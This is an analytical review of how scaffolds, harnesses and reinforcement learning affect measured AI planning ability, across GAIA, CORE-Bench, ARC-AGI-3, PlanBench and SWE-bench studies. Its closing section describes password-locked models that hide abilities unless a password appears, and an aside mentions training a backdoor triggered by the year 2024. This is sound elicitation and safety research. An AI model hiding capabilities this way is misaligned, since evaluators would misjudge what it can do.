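*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting any data, then ran five models up to three times on each of 139 questions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns exclude runs that crashed because of a software bug.

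| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, crashed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap was largest for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with the loop and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap.

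The 28-point gap for Opus is probably an overestimate. The bug mostly affected Claude models in the two structured scaffolds, and it crashed runs when the models fetched web pages, so the runs that finished may have been on easier questions. Counting the crashed runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, but that is probably an underestimate, because a crash reveals little about a model's ability. Even if all three scaffolds were equally good, noise could produce a gap of a few points between the best and worst scores, like GPT-5.5's.

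A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. The loop had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both structured scaffolds, as one would expect if the search tool accounted for much of the improvement. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner, but neither was better for both Gemini and Haiku. Gemini answered 86% of the harder questions correctly with plan-then-execute and 75% with planner-actor-rater. Haiku answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly with plan-then-execute, clearly worse than with either of the other scaffolds.

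Starace also switched off reasoning in every model to control costs. A model that cannot reason before it acts may well benefit from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, but a reasoning model would often write one anyway. So the gaps might be much smaller with reasoning on, which is how people now use these models.

One of Starace's hypotheses was that planning first would help most on questions that come with documents to read. This was true for only one of the ten combinations of model and difficulty, and that advantage disappeared when crashed runs were excluded. The test was weak, though, because there were only 16 such questions. The structured scaffolds seemed to help models recover from mistakes. On the harder questions, runs in which a tool failed still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time with the loop, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with plan-then-execute.

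### Programming agents

Companies have put far more work into scaffolds for programming than into those for general questions. In February 2026, METR tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give models a longer time horizon than its own simpler scaffolds. Codex is a loop with a good file editor. Claude Code is a loop that can also start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both come with elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. At each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The program then carries out the best-rated action.

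METR repeatedly resampled its data to see how often each product would win. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, effectively a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

These were demanding baselines, since METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The products were also at some disadvantage. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, not the version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted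 it anyway. A scaffold can get a model to write a plan, but the model may then stick to the plan when it should start again.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points across scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than noise. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. This matters when the overhang depends on a budget, because a scaffold that uses far fewer tokens allows many more attempts. Two scaffolds with equal pass rates can therefore solve very different numbers of tasks on the same budget.

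The best-known large gain comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that the model did much better in Claude Code, the team confirmed a score of 78%. They then corrected the grading, which had rejected some valid answers over tiny rounding differences, and the score rose to 95%.

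Of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, 36 came with the new scaffold and 17 with the new grading. The post gives no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is 42% against 78%, which is still a very large gain for switching to an existing product.

Even so, it is not clear that Claude Code brought out hidden planning ability. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, higher than Opus 4.5 did there and almost 10 points higher than its own score in Claude Code. It would be odd if the newer model were worse at the task. The team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered Opus 4.5, or that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop, which makes the first explanation more plausible. I suspect much of the gain came from leaving a scaffold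 that suited Opus 4.5 poorly.

### ARC-AGI-3

The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, and the player learns little more from the system prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on how many levels the player clears and how many actions it uses compared with a human baseline.

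The foundation tests models in two harnesses. After each move, the Standard harness sends back the earlier observations and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It drops the oldest turns once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, and it invites the model to write down anything it may need later. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary, a technique developers call compaction.

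The difference first drew attention in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the model had to work out the game again after every move because it could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. Keeping that reasoning and summarising old turns raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it leaves provider-specific settings out of official scores to keep comparisons fair.

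By September it was reporting both. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for one model at different settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%, a score from the adapted setup. The model scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

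With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. A plausible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks in private and then loses the result. If so, the Standard harness measures how well a model records its thinking as much as how well it plans.

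### Which part of the harness matters

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) analyzes the gap by changing one component at a time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing four of the games.

| What the harness kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Visible replies, with an invitation to take notes; oldest turns dropped (Standard) | 9 |
| The same, but with old turns summarised | 63 |
| Summaries, without the invitation to take notes | 36 |
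| Summaries and the model's private reasoning, without the invitation (Provider Adapter) | 72 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap by itself. Private reasoning also helped, but mainly as a substitute for notes. These numbers are uncertain because each average uses only one run per game. When Lencevicius repeated one game on the Standard harness, the score fell from 58 to 18. Using a different run of that game in the third row would raise the row's average from 36 to 50. Lencevicius also chose games where the published gap was large. The result for summaries is the most reliable because it does not depend on the disputed run.

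In a second experiment, forgetting a fact hurt models' performance only when they could not look it up again. Lencevicius gave models a fact early in a long episode and later asked them to pick it from ten options, after the harness had dropped the turn that contained it. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, which is slightly worse than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 200 and 0 episodes, respectively.

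A model unsurprisingly fails when it no longer has the information it needs, but the same forgetting does no harm when it can get the information again. A programming agent can reread a file or rerun a test, whereas an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has worked out the rules from moves it made an hour ago, and no file contains them. This could explain much of why changing the surrounding software makes a small difference in programming and a huge one in these games, although Lencevicius does not claim that the artificial test carries over to real tasks.

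The result also fits the argument that a model can have every skill it needs except one. Here the missing skill was memory, and adding it raised the average from 9 to 63 in one step. The models Huang and colleagues tested benefited little from having files for notes, but the planning questions in that study were much shorter than these games, so the models probably had less to forget.

### How far the same model can go

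*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) gave models much more than memory by running them in Codex, where they could keep files and write and run programs. One version of the agent had no instructions specific to ARC-AGI-3. Another organised the records by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and used a script to restart lost games. Neither version contained rules or solutions for particular games. Together with OpenAI's results, these tests give four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, all at its highest reasoning setting.

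| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old turns summarised | 38.3% |
| General Codex agent | 89.6% |
| Codex agent organised for these games | 97.9% |

The conditions differed in that Rodionov's agents, for example, saw pictures of the games as well as text and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. But an 85-point gap is far too large for such differences to explain. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4% on the official test, reached 50% in the general Codex agent and 71% in the specialised one. That 71% matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the general agent at the same reasoning setting, so the specialised scaffold improved the score about as much as one model release did.

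Whether this is a planning overhang depends on which setup is treated as the default. The overhang is enormous when measured from the Standard harness, and anyone who took the official scores as the limit of these models would have badly underestimated them. But hardly anyone uses a model that way. OpenAI's own products already retained the model's reasoning and summarised old turns when OpenAI ran its test. For someone already using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the specialised scaffold added only 8 points, though there was little room left for improvement.

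The specialised scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score at high effort by 26 points but used almost seven times as many tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from more computation, and Rodionov's experiments do not separate this from the effect of the scaffold itself. Another change, which needed much less computation, also helped. The general agent had been told to continue until it finished. Rodionov instead told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody read the reports, but a script told the agent to carry on and suggested rereading the task if necessary. With this change, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 points.

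### Why the comparisons disagree

The size of the gain probably depends most on the baseline scaffold. METR compared good scaffolds with each other and found no difference. CORE-Agent and the Standard harness both suited the newest models poorly, and changing them produced very large gains, though their designers had sensible reasons for choosing a common setup. A large gap between two scaffolds can mean that the better one is remarkable or that the worse one is broken, and these cases look more like the second.

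A scaffold's effect depends on the type of task too. Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction also raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a separate set of mazes, but on practical terminal tasks its effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Vats and Golev found small differences on terminal tasks as well. A scaffold may have less to add on these tasks because developers have trained models heavily on such work and the state of the task stays on disk, where an agent can inspect it.

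Some gains come from tuning a scaffold to the test. A designer who watches an agent fail at particular games will fix those failures, and some of the fixes won't help elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps scores from specialised harnesses off the official leaderboard and warns against treating them as progress towards general intelligence. It also predicts that the best general ideas will move into the models or the services around them, as chain of thought did when it went from a prompting technique to part of OpenAI's o1. Methods for keeping reasoning and summarising old turns had already been built in this way.

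### Eliciting a plan and supplying one

A scaffold can also improve results by doing the planning itself, as in the system that La Malfa and colleagues tested on GPT-5.4. The language model turns a description of the problem into a structured summary and then into PDDL, a formal planning language. A classical planning program such as Fast Downward then searches for a plan. If the search fails or a validator finds an error, the model picks a specialised helper to repair the PDDL, for up to four rounds. Finally, a model translates the plan back into English.

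GPT-5.4's PlanBench scores rose sharply when it was paired with the planner Fast Downward. In this setup, the model only has to describe what each action requires and what it changes, and Fast Downward works out where the actions lead. The gain shows that GPT-5.4 is good at writing formal descriptions, which is useful but is a different ability from planning.

The other results fit this reading. Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97% of the problems alone, gained nothing from the planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the hardest Sokoban corridors fell from 78% to 20% with the system, presumably because mistakes in the translation outweighed the benefit of the planner's search. On everyday scheduling problems, such as finding a time for a meeting, GPT-5.4 did about as well with the system as without it.

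Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a better planning structure improves an agent but does not by itself show that the model is more capable. Where the planning happens matters a great deal for the overhang hypothesis, though not for someone who only wants to know what a complete system can do, including what harm it could cause. Classical planners work only on problems that someone can state formally, so attaching one to a model reveals little about how well the model could plan a research programme.

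*Tree of Thoughts*, the 2023 scaffold for the Game of 24, partly elicited ability that GPT-4 already had and partly added to it. The jump from 4% to 45% of games solved came mostly from existing ability, because GPT-4 itself judged which steps could still reach 24. The further rise to 74% came more from the program, which kept track of five candidates at once. Reasoning models now do much of this bookkeeping in their own chain of thought.

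Models that write their own planning programs are harder to classify. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run code, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. The search ran in ordinary code, but the model had worked out the rules and decided what to search for. I would count this as elicited planning, since the harness supplied only a general tool. ARC Prize is more cautious and treats the score as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

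Models might also write better scaffolds (also called harnesses) for themselves, as *The Agency Overhang* suggested. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3. Models built a harness from a minimal starting point, saw its results on five practice games, and could revise it twice without human help. The experiment covered 27 separate attempts and tested every version on games the model had not practised on. Models could do the engineering, but their revisions did not reliably improve the harness, even though people had already shown that much better harnesses exist for the same models.

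## Whether training adds planning ability or releases it

Unlike a scaffold, training changes a model's weights, so better planning after training may come from a new ability rather than a hidden one. Forecasters care about the difference because releasing a hidden ability should take few resources, while teaching a new one takes data, computing power and a way to tell good plans from bad ones.

A rough test is to compare the amount of training with the size and breadth of the gain. If a few hundred examples or a tiny change in the weights produce a large gain, and the gain extends to tasks unlike the training examples, most of the ability was probably there already. If the gain takes a great deal of data and doesn't extend beyond the training tasks, the training probably taught it. Breadth matters because a little training can also teach a new but narrow behavior. For example, Redwood Research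 guesses that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave badly whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt.

### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the same model after reinforcement learning. They let both models attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

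pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 16 attempts | Within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% |

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 20%. Over 256 attempts, both versions would almost certainly solve it at least once, so the base model could already produce a correct solution and training only made it do so more often. A base model that catches up over many attempts is therefore evidence that training released an existing ability. If the base model still fails after hundreds of attempts, training seems more likely to have added the ability.

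The formula applies to one problem at a time. More attempts help a model with an average score of 2% if it solves each problem 2% of the time, but not if it solves 2% of the problems every time and never solves the rest.

Lucky guesses also weaken the inference. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American school maths competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that narrowed the answer down to 100 numbers and then picked at random would pick the right one within 256 attempts 92% of the time, without solving the problem. Plans are harder to guess. If a puzzle has a single valid plan of ten steps, with four possible actions at each step, a set of 256 random plans would include it about once in 4,000 tests.

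A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In Blocksworld, a validator can check every plan, so running a model 256 times is itself a form of elicitation. Business plans have no such validator, so one good attempt among 256 would be hard to identify.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning releases ability

The main evidence for release comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when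 each had 128 attempts per problem. In another training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for single attempts, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model favour solutions that usually worked and lose some of its rarer ones.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to check whether it had reached correct answers by luck. They looked at 25 of the hardest school maths problems, each of which the model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution used sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. None of their experiments involved planning.

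They also estimated how much ability the training had left unused. With each of six reinforcement learning methods, the trained model's score on a single attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The gap is large, but capturing all of it would require picking out a correct answer whenever one appeared among the 256 attempts, which only someone who already had the answers could do.

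*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the untrained model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. The problems had counted as failures only because the original test used the model's single most likely answer. Much of the gain from short training was in formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

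The size of the change to the weights is another clue. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to hold a course in arithmetic. Fine-tuning on worked examples required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, probably because the model also had to learn the style of the examples. This is a very clear case of release, but the maths is easy and Qwen models already know a lot of it.

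### Getting the same gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with a method called power sampling, which weights each complete solution by its probability raised to a power. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to one solution that starts with step A, and 20% to each of three solutions that start with step B. When it writes one token at a time, the model starts with B 60% of the time, although the most likely solution starts with A. If the power is 2, A gets a weight of 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely first step. Power sampling therefore chooses a first step by where it leads, which is a crude form of planning.

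Nobody can list every possible solution, so the program approximates the result by repeatedly rewriting the answer from a random point and tending to keep the more probable version. Karan and Du report that this nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and beat it on a programming test outside the subject of the reinforcement training. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduces the finding and adds that power sampling helps less on models that have already had reinforcement learning, as expected if both methods do much the same thing.

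The equivalence did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning and raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling from the base model did not consistently improve the score on these problems. On MATH500, power sampling raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. The AIME answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a longer limit might have helped.

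Zhang and colleagues then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the trained model's most likely next token differed from its own, they used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the AIME score rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain alone. When they used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%, so the trained model's choice of token mattered.

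The base model wrote 96% of every solution, but I think it goes a bit too far to read this as release. The other 4% is about 250 tokens in an average response of 6,217, and the trained model supplied them exactly where the two models disagreed. A weak chess player who got a grandmaster's move at every disagreement would also play many of the moves alone. The experiment shows that training changed a small number of decisions, but not that the base model could have found those decisions without help. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) has a similar design. A base model writes the text, while a classifier taken from a reasoning model decides when to switch on particular reasoning behaviours inside it. Even if this restores the whole gain, the timing comes from the classifier, and good timing may be most of the skill in planning.

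### Problems the base model never solves

Reinforcement learning works poorly on problems the model rarely solves. In the standard method, the model attempts a problem several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 72% of the time. At 0.1%, it contains none 98% of the time. A base model's limits may therefore look like limits of reinforcement learning because training had no successful attempts to learn from.

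Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for a way around this. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the weaker model trained on them before going through ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 on maths tests was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, compared with 0.5 points lower after ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

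The two tests for release give opposite results here. The models solved problems they had failed 256 times, which suggests that training added ability. But the teacher supplied only a few dozen worked solutions, far too few to teach the mathematics involved, which suggests that training released ability the models already had. Most likely, the models knew the mathematics but lacked habits such as trying several approaches and checking for consistency, which the teacher's solutions were designed to show.

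Pass@k can rise even when training uses no correct answers or checker. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), it rose after light fine-tuning moved a model towards its own power-sampled answers. The paper interprets this as existing capacity that the training revealed. Pass@k at a few hundred attempts therefore estimates what a model can easily reach, but is a poor guide to the full range of its abilities.

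The strongest evidence that training adds planning ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player designs a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A puzzle might ask for a machine that accepts only tapes containing the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a new programming language for the machines, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each test puzzle and solved none of them.

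Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so Sun and colleagues first gave the model partial credit for each tape that its machine sorted correctly. This led the model to occasionally build a perfect machine, and they then rewarded only perfect machines. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

No finite number of failures proves that the model's original chance of success was zero. A model with a success rate of 0.02% would probably fail all 128 attempts at a puzzle, yet would solve it 86% of the time within 10,000. But a chance that small hardly counts as an ability that a better prompt might bring out. At the experiment's usual settings, those 450 steps used about 350,000 attempts, and they followed a stage of training designed for these puzzles, so by any practical standard the model learned something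 new.

The result does suggest that ability can appear abruptly. A developer tracking only the share of solved puzzles would have seen it stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then reach 100%, much as happened with the tiny model on the star graphs. Designing such a machine requires looking ahead, since every tape must end up in the right place, but it is closer to programming than to planning a project. In separate experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

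### Training on planning tasks

Fewer studies examine planning itself, and most of those measure how much training helps, not whether the model already had the ability. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, come closest to testing whether the gains from training extend to other domains. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on 40,000 solved planning problems, 4,000 from each of ten domains such as Blocksworld and package delivery. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two domains it had not trained on.

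Replacing the names of objects and actions with arbitrary symbols also caused a large drop. Belcamino and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a validator checking the model's plans. Reinforcement learning reached its best level in half as many passes through the data as fine-tuning, but the success rate in the unfamiliar domains stayed at zero. Under the rough test, this counts as teaching, because the training used a lot of data and produced no general gain. But the model was very small, and it learned to write plans directly without reasoning first. Frontier models handle new planning problems with random names far better, so the failure is specific to this kind of training on a model of this size.

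Examples may be a bad way to teach or release planning. *CARL* (2026) finds that models do better on planning tests after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on example solutions, and offers two explanations. The examples usually contain only the final plan, not the thinking behind it. A problem also often has many valid plans, and a model trained on one of them may memorise it.

In *Planner-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved two Qwen3 models at planning trips. Before training, the models could handle single items but had trouble coordinating their searches and meeting every constraint at once. This resembles the argument that a model may lack only one part. After training, the 32-billion-weight model peaked at 56.9%, only slightly better than the 8-billion-weight model.

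*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) found large gains in a simulated world where an agent carries out simple science experiments. Qwen3-4B completed 3.9% of the tasks before training and between 29% and 34% after 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. When the simulation sometimes gave hints during training, such as telling the agent to enter the laboratory, the trained model completed between 34% and 40% when tested without hints. Qwen3-8B went from 21.9% to as much as 60.9%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5.4.

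These gains are large, and the training was tiny compared with pretraining, but the results are compatible with either account because an average score doesn't show how successes were spread across tasks. If the smaller model originally had a 3.9% chance on every task, it would have completed 98% of them within 100 attempts, and training only made it reliable. If it always completed the same few tasks and never the others, training added a great deal.

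Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison over many attempts in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their agent answered questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions required two searches in order because the second query depended on the first result. For example, the agent had to find a film's director before it could search for the director's nationality. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 search problems, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on expert solutions, and gave each version 64 attempts at 100 questions that required sequential searches.

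The original model solved 77 of these questions at least once, the one trained with reinforcement learning 81, and the fine-tuned one 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives agents new capabilities when a task requires steps that build on each other. The evidence for this is thin, because the model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning, since the model trained with it solved nine sequential questions that the fine-tuned model missed and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Fine-tuning, which taught the agent to copy an expert's searches, apparently made it somewhat worse at planning its own.

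### A programming agent with borrowed plans

The most detailed evidence on planning in realistic work comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They built a program that translates messages between a scaffold and its model, so any model can run inside an unmodified scaffold such as Claude Code. This let them change only the source of the plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model without a reasoning mode, did the work in every case. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

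| Author of the plan | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two Opus scores differ in whether Claude Code could pass minor subtasks to other models. Opus was the more capable model overall, yet Sonnet's plans worked better, perhaps because they were more explicit and suited a weaker model.

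Only the first 5.4 points are elicitation, since the model got them from its own plan. The further 9.6 points came from Sonnet's plans. They show that better plans help this model a lot, but not that it can write them. A plan from Sonnet might also already contain the diagnosis of the bug, because the planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing anything.

Thangarajah and colleagues next tried to train the model to plan. GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, planned and then fixed issues inside Claude Code, and the researchers kept the 576 records in which the fix was correct. Fine-tuning on the complete records raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 42.8% to 52.8% without a plan and to 55.8% with its own plan, close to the result with plans from Opus. Fine-tuning on only the planning phase gave 53.8% without a plan and 53.2% with one.

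They interpret this to mean that the planning records taught the model to organise its work well at every turn, while the complete records also taught it to use a written plan. The claim about using a written plan is based on a difference of three points, or 15 issues. The planning records also contained much more than plans. They provided over 14,000 training samples, about 25 per issue, and many of these must have shown how to explore code in Claude Code.

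A gain of ten points from 576 records looks like the release of an ability the model already had. In *LIMI* (2025), a more extreme example, 78 samples of agent work brought a model to 73.5% on a test of agent tasks, well ahead of models trained on up to 128 times as much data. But each of these records is long, and the complete set in *DCAS* came to over 36,000 samples from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model can extend what a model can do. *DCAS* also acknowledges that it did not train the model on execution alone, on an equal amount of other text, or on records with bad plans, so the benefit of planning can't be separated from the benefit of seeing successful work.

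Transfer to other scaffolds is the better test, because a general planning skill should work in all of them. This table compares the original model with the version trained on the complete records.

| Scaffold | No plan, original | No plan, trained | Own plan, original | Own plan, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
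| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

In a newer version of Claude Code, the trained model did slightly better still, scoring 54.6% and 57.2%. It also improved in the two unfamiliar scaffolds, but by much less: 1.6 to 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 to 10.0 in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model acquired a transferable planning skill. Some of the improvement does seem to transfer, but most of it came from learning to work in Claude Code.

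Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse outside the setting it was trained in. Before doing their own training, the researchers tested four models that other teams had fine-tuned for programming. One of these, SWE-Lego, fixed 52.6% of issues in OpenHands, the scaffold it had trained with, but only 8.4% in OpenCode. Qwen3-32B, the model it was fine-tuned from, fixed 18.4% in OpenCode. SWE-Lego could still program, but it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode could not read, so in most attempts the scaffold received no usable action. Training had created an elicitation gap, and anyone who tested the model only in OpenCode would have badly underestimated its ability.

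The other models also scored lower outside familiar scaffolds, though still higher than their originals. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drop to the fine-tuning because the original models' scores varied by fewer percentage points. The contrast is weaker in relative terms, since the original Qwen3-32B scored 3.6 times as high on its best scaffold as on its worst, a larger ratio than for two of the three models derived from it.

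### Whether failure to elicit shows absence

SWE-Lego's ability was easy to confirm because the model showed it in another scaffold. Usually nobody knows whether a model that fails has a hidden ability. Researchers can instead hide an ability on purpose and check whether the usual methods recover it. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform normally when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it does not. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the full ability. It could also restore abilities that the demonstrations did not cover and that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which used only scores for the model's own attempts, often worked too, but less reliably.

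Later work hid abilities more thoroughly. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompts could still recover the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover them on a programming task. Failing to find an ability with prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, and failing to find it after fine-tuning on good examples is considerably stronger evidence.

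These experiments make elicitation easier in one respect, because a locked model had already shown the whole ability before a small amount of later training hid it. In a natural planning overhang, the model may have all the necessary skills but never have used them together. Fine-tuning might then need to combine those skills as well as uncover them, and success with passwords is little evidence of how many examples that would take.

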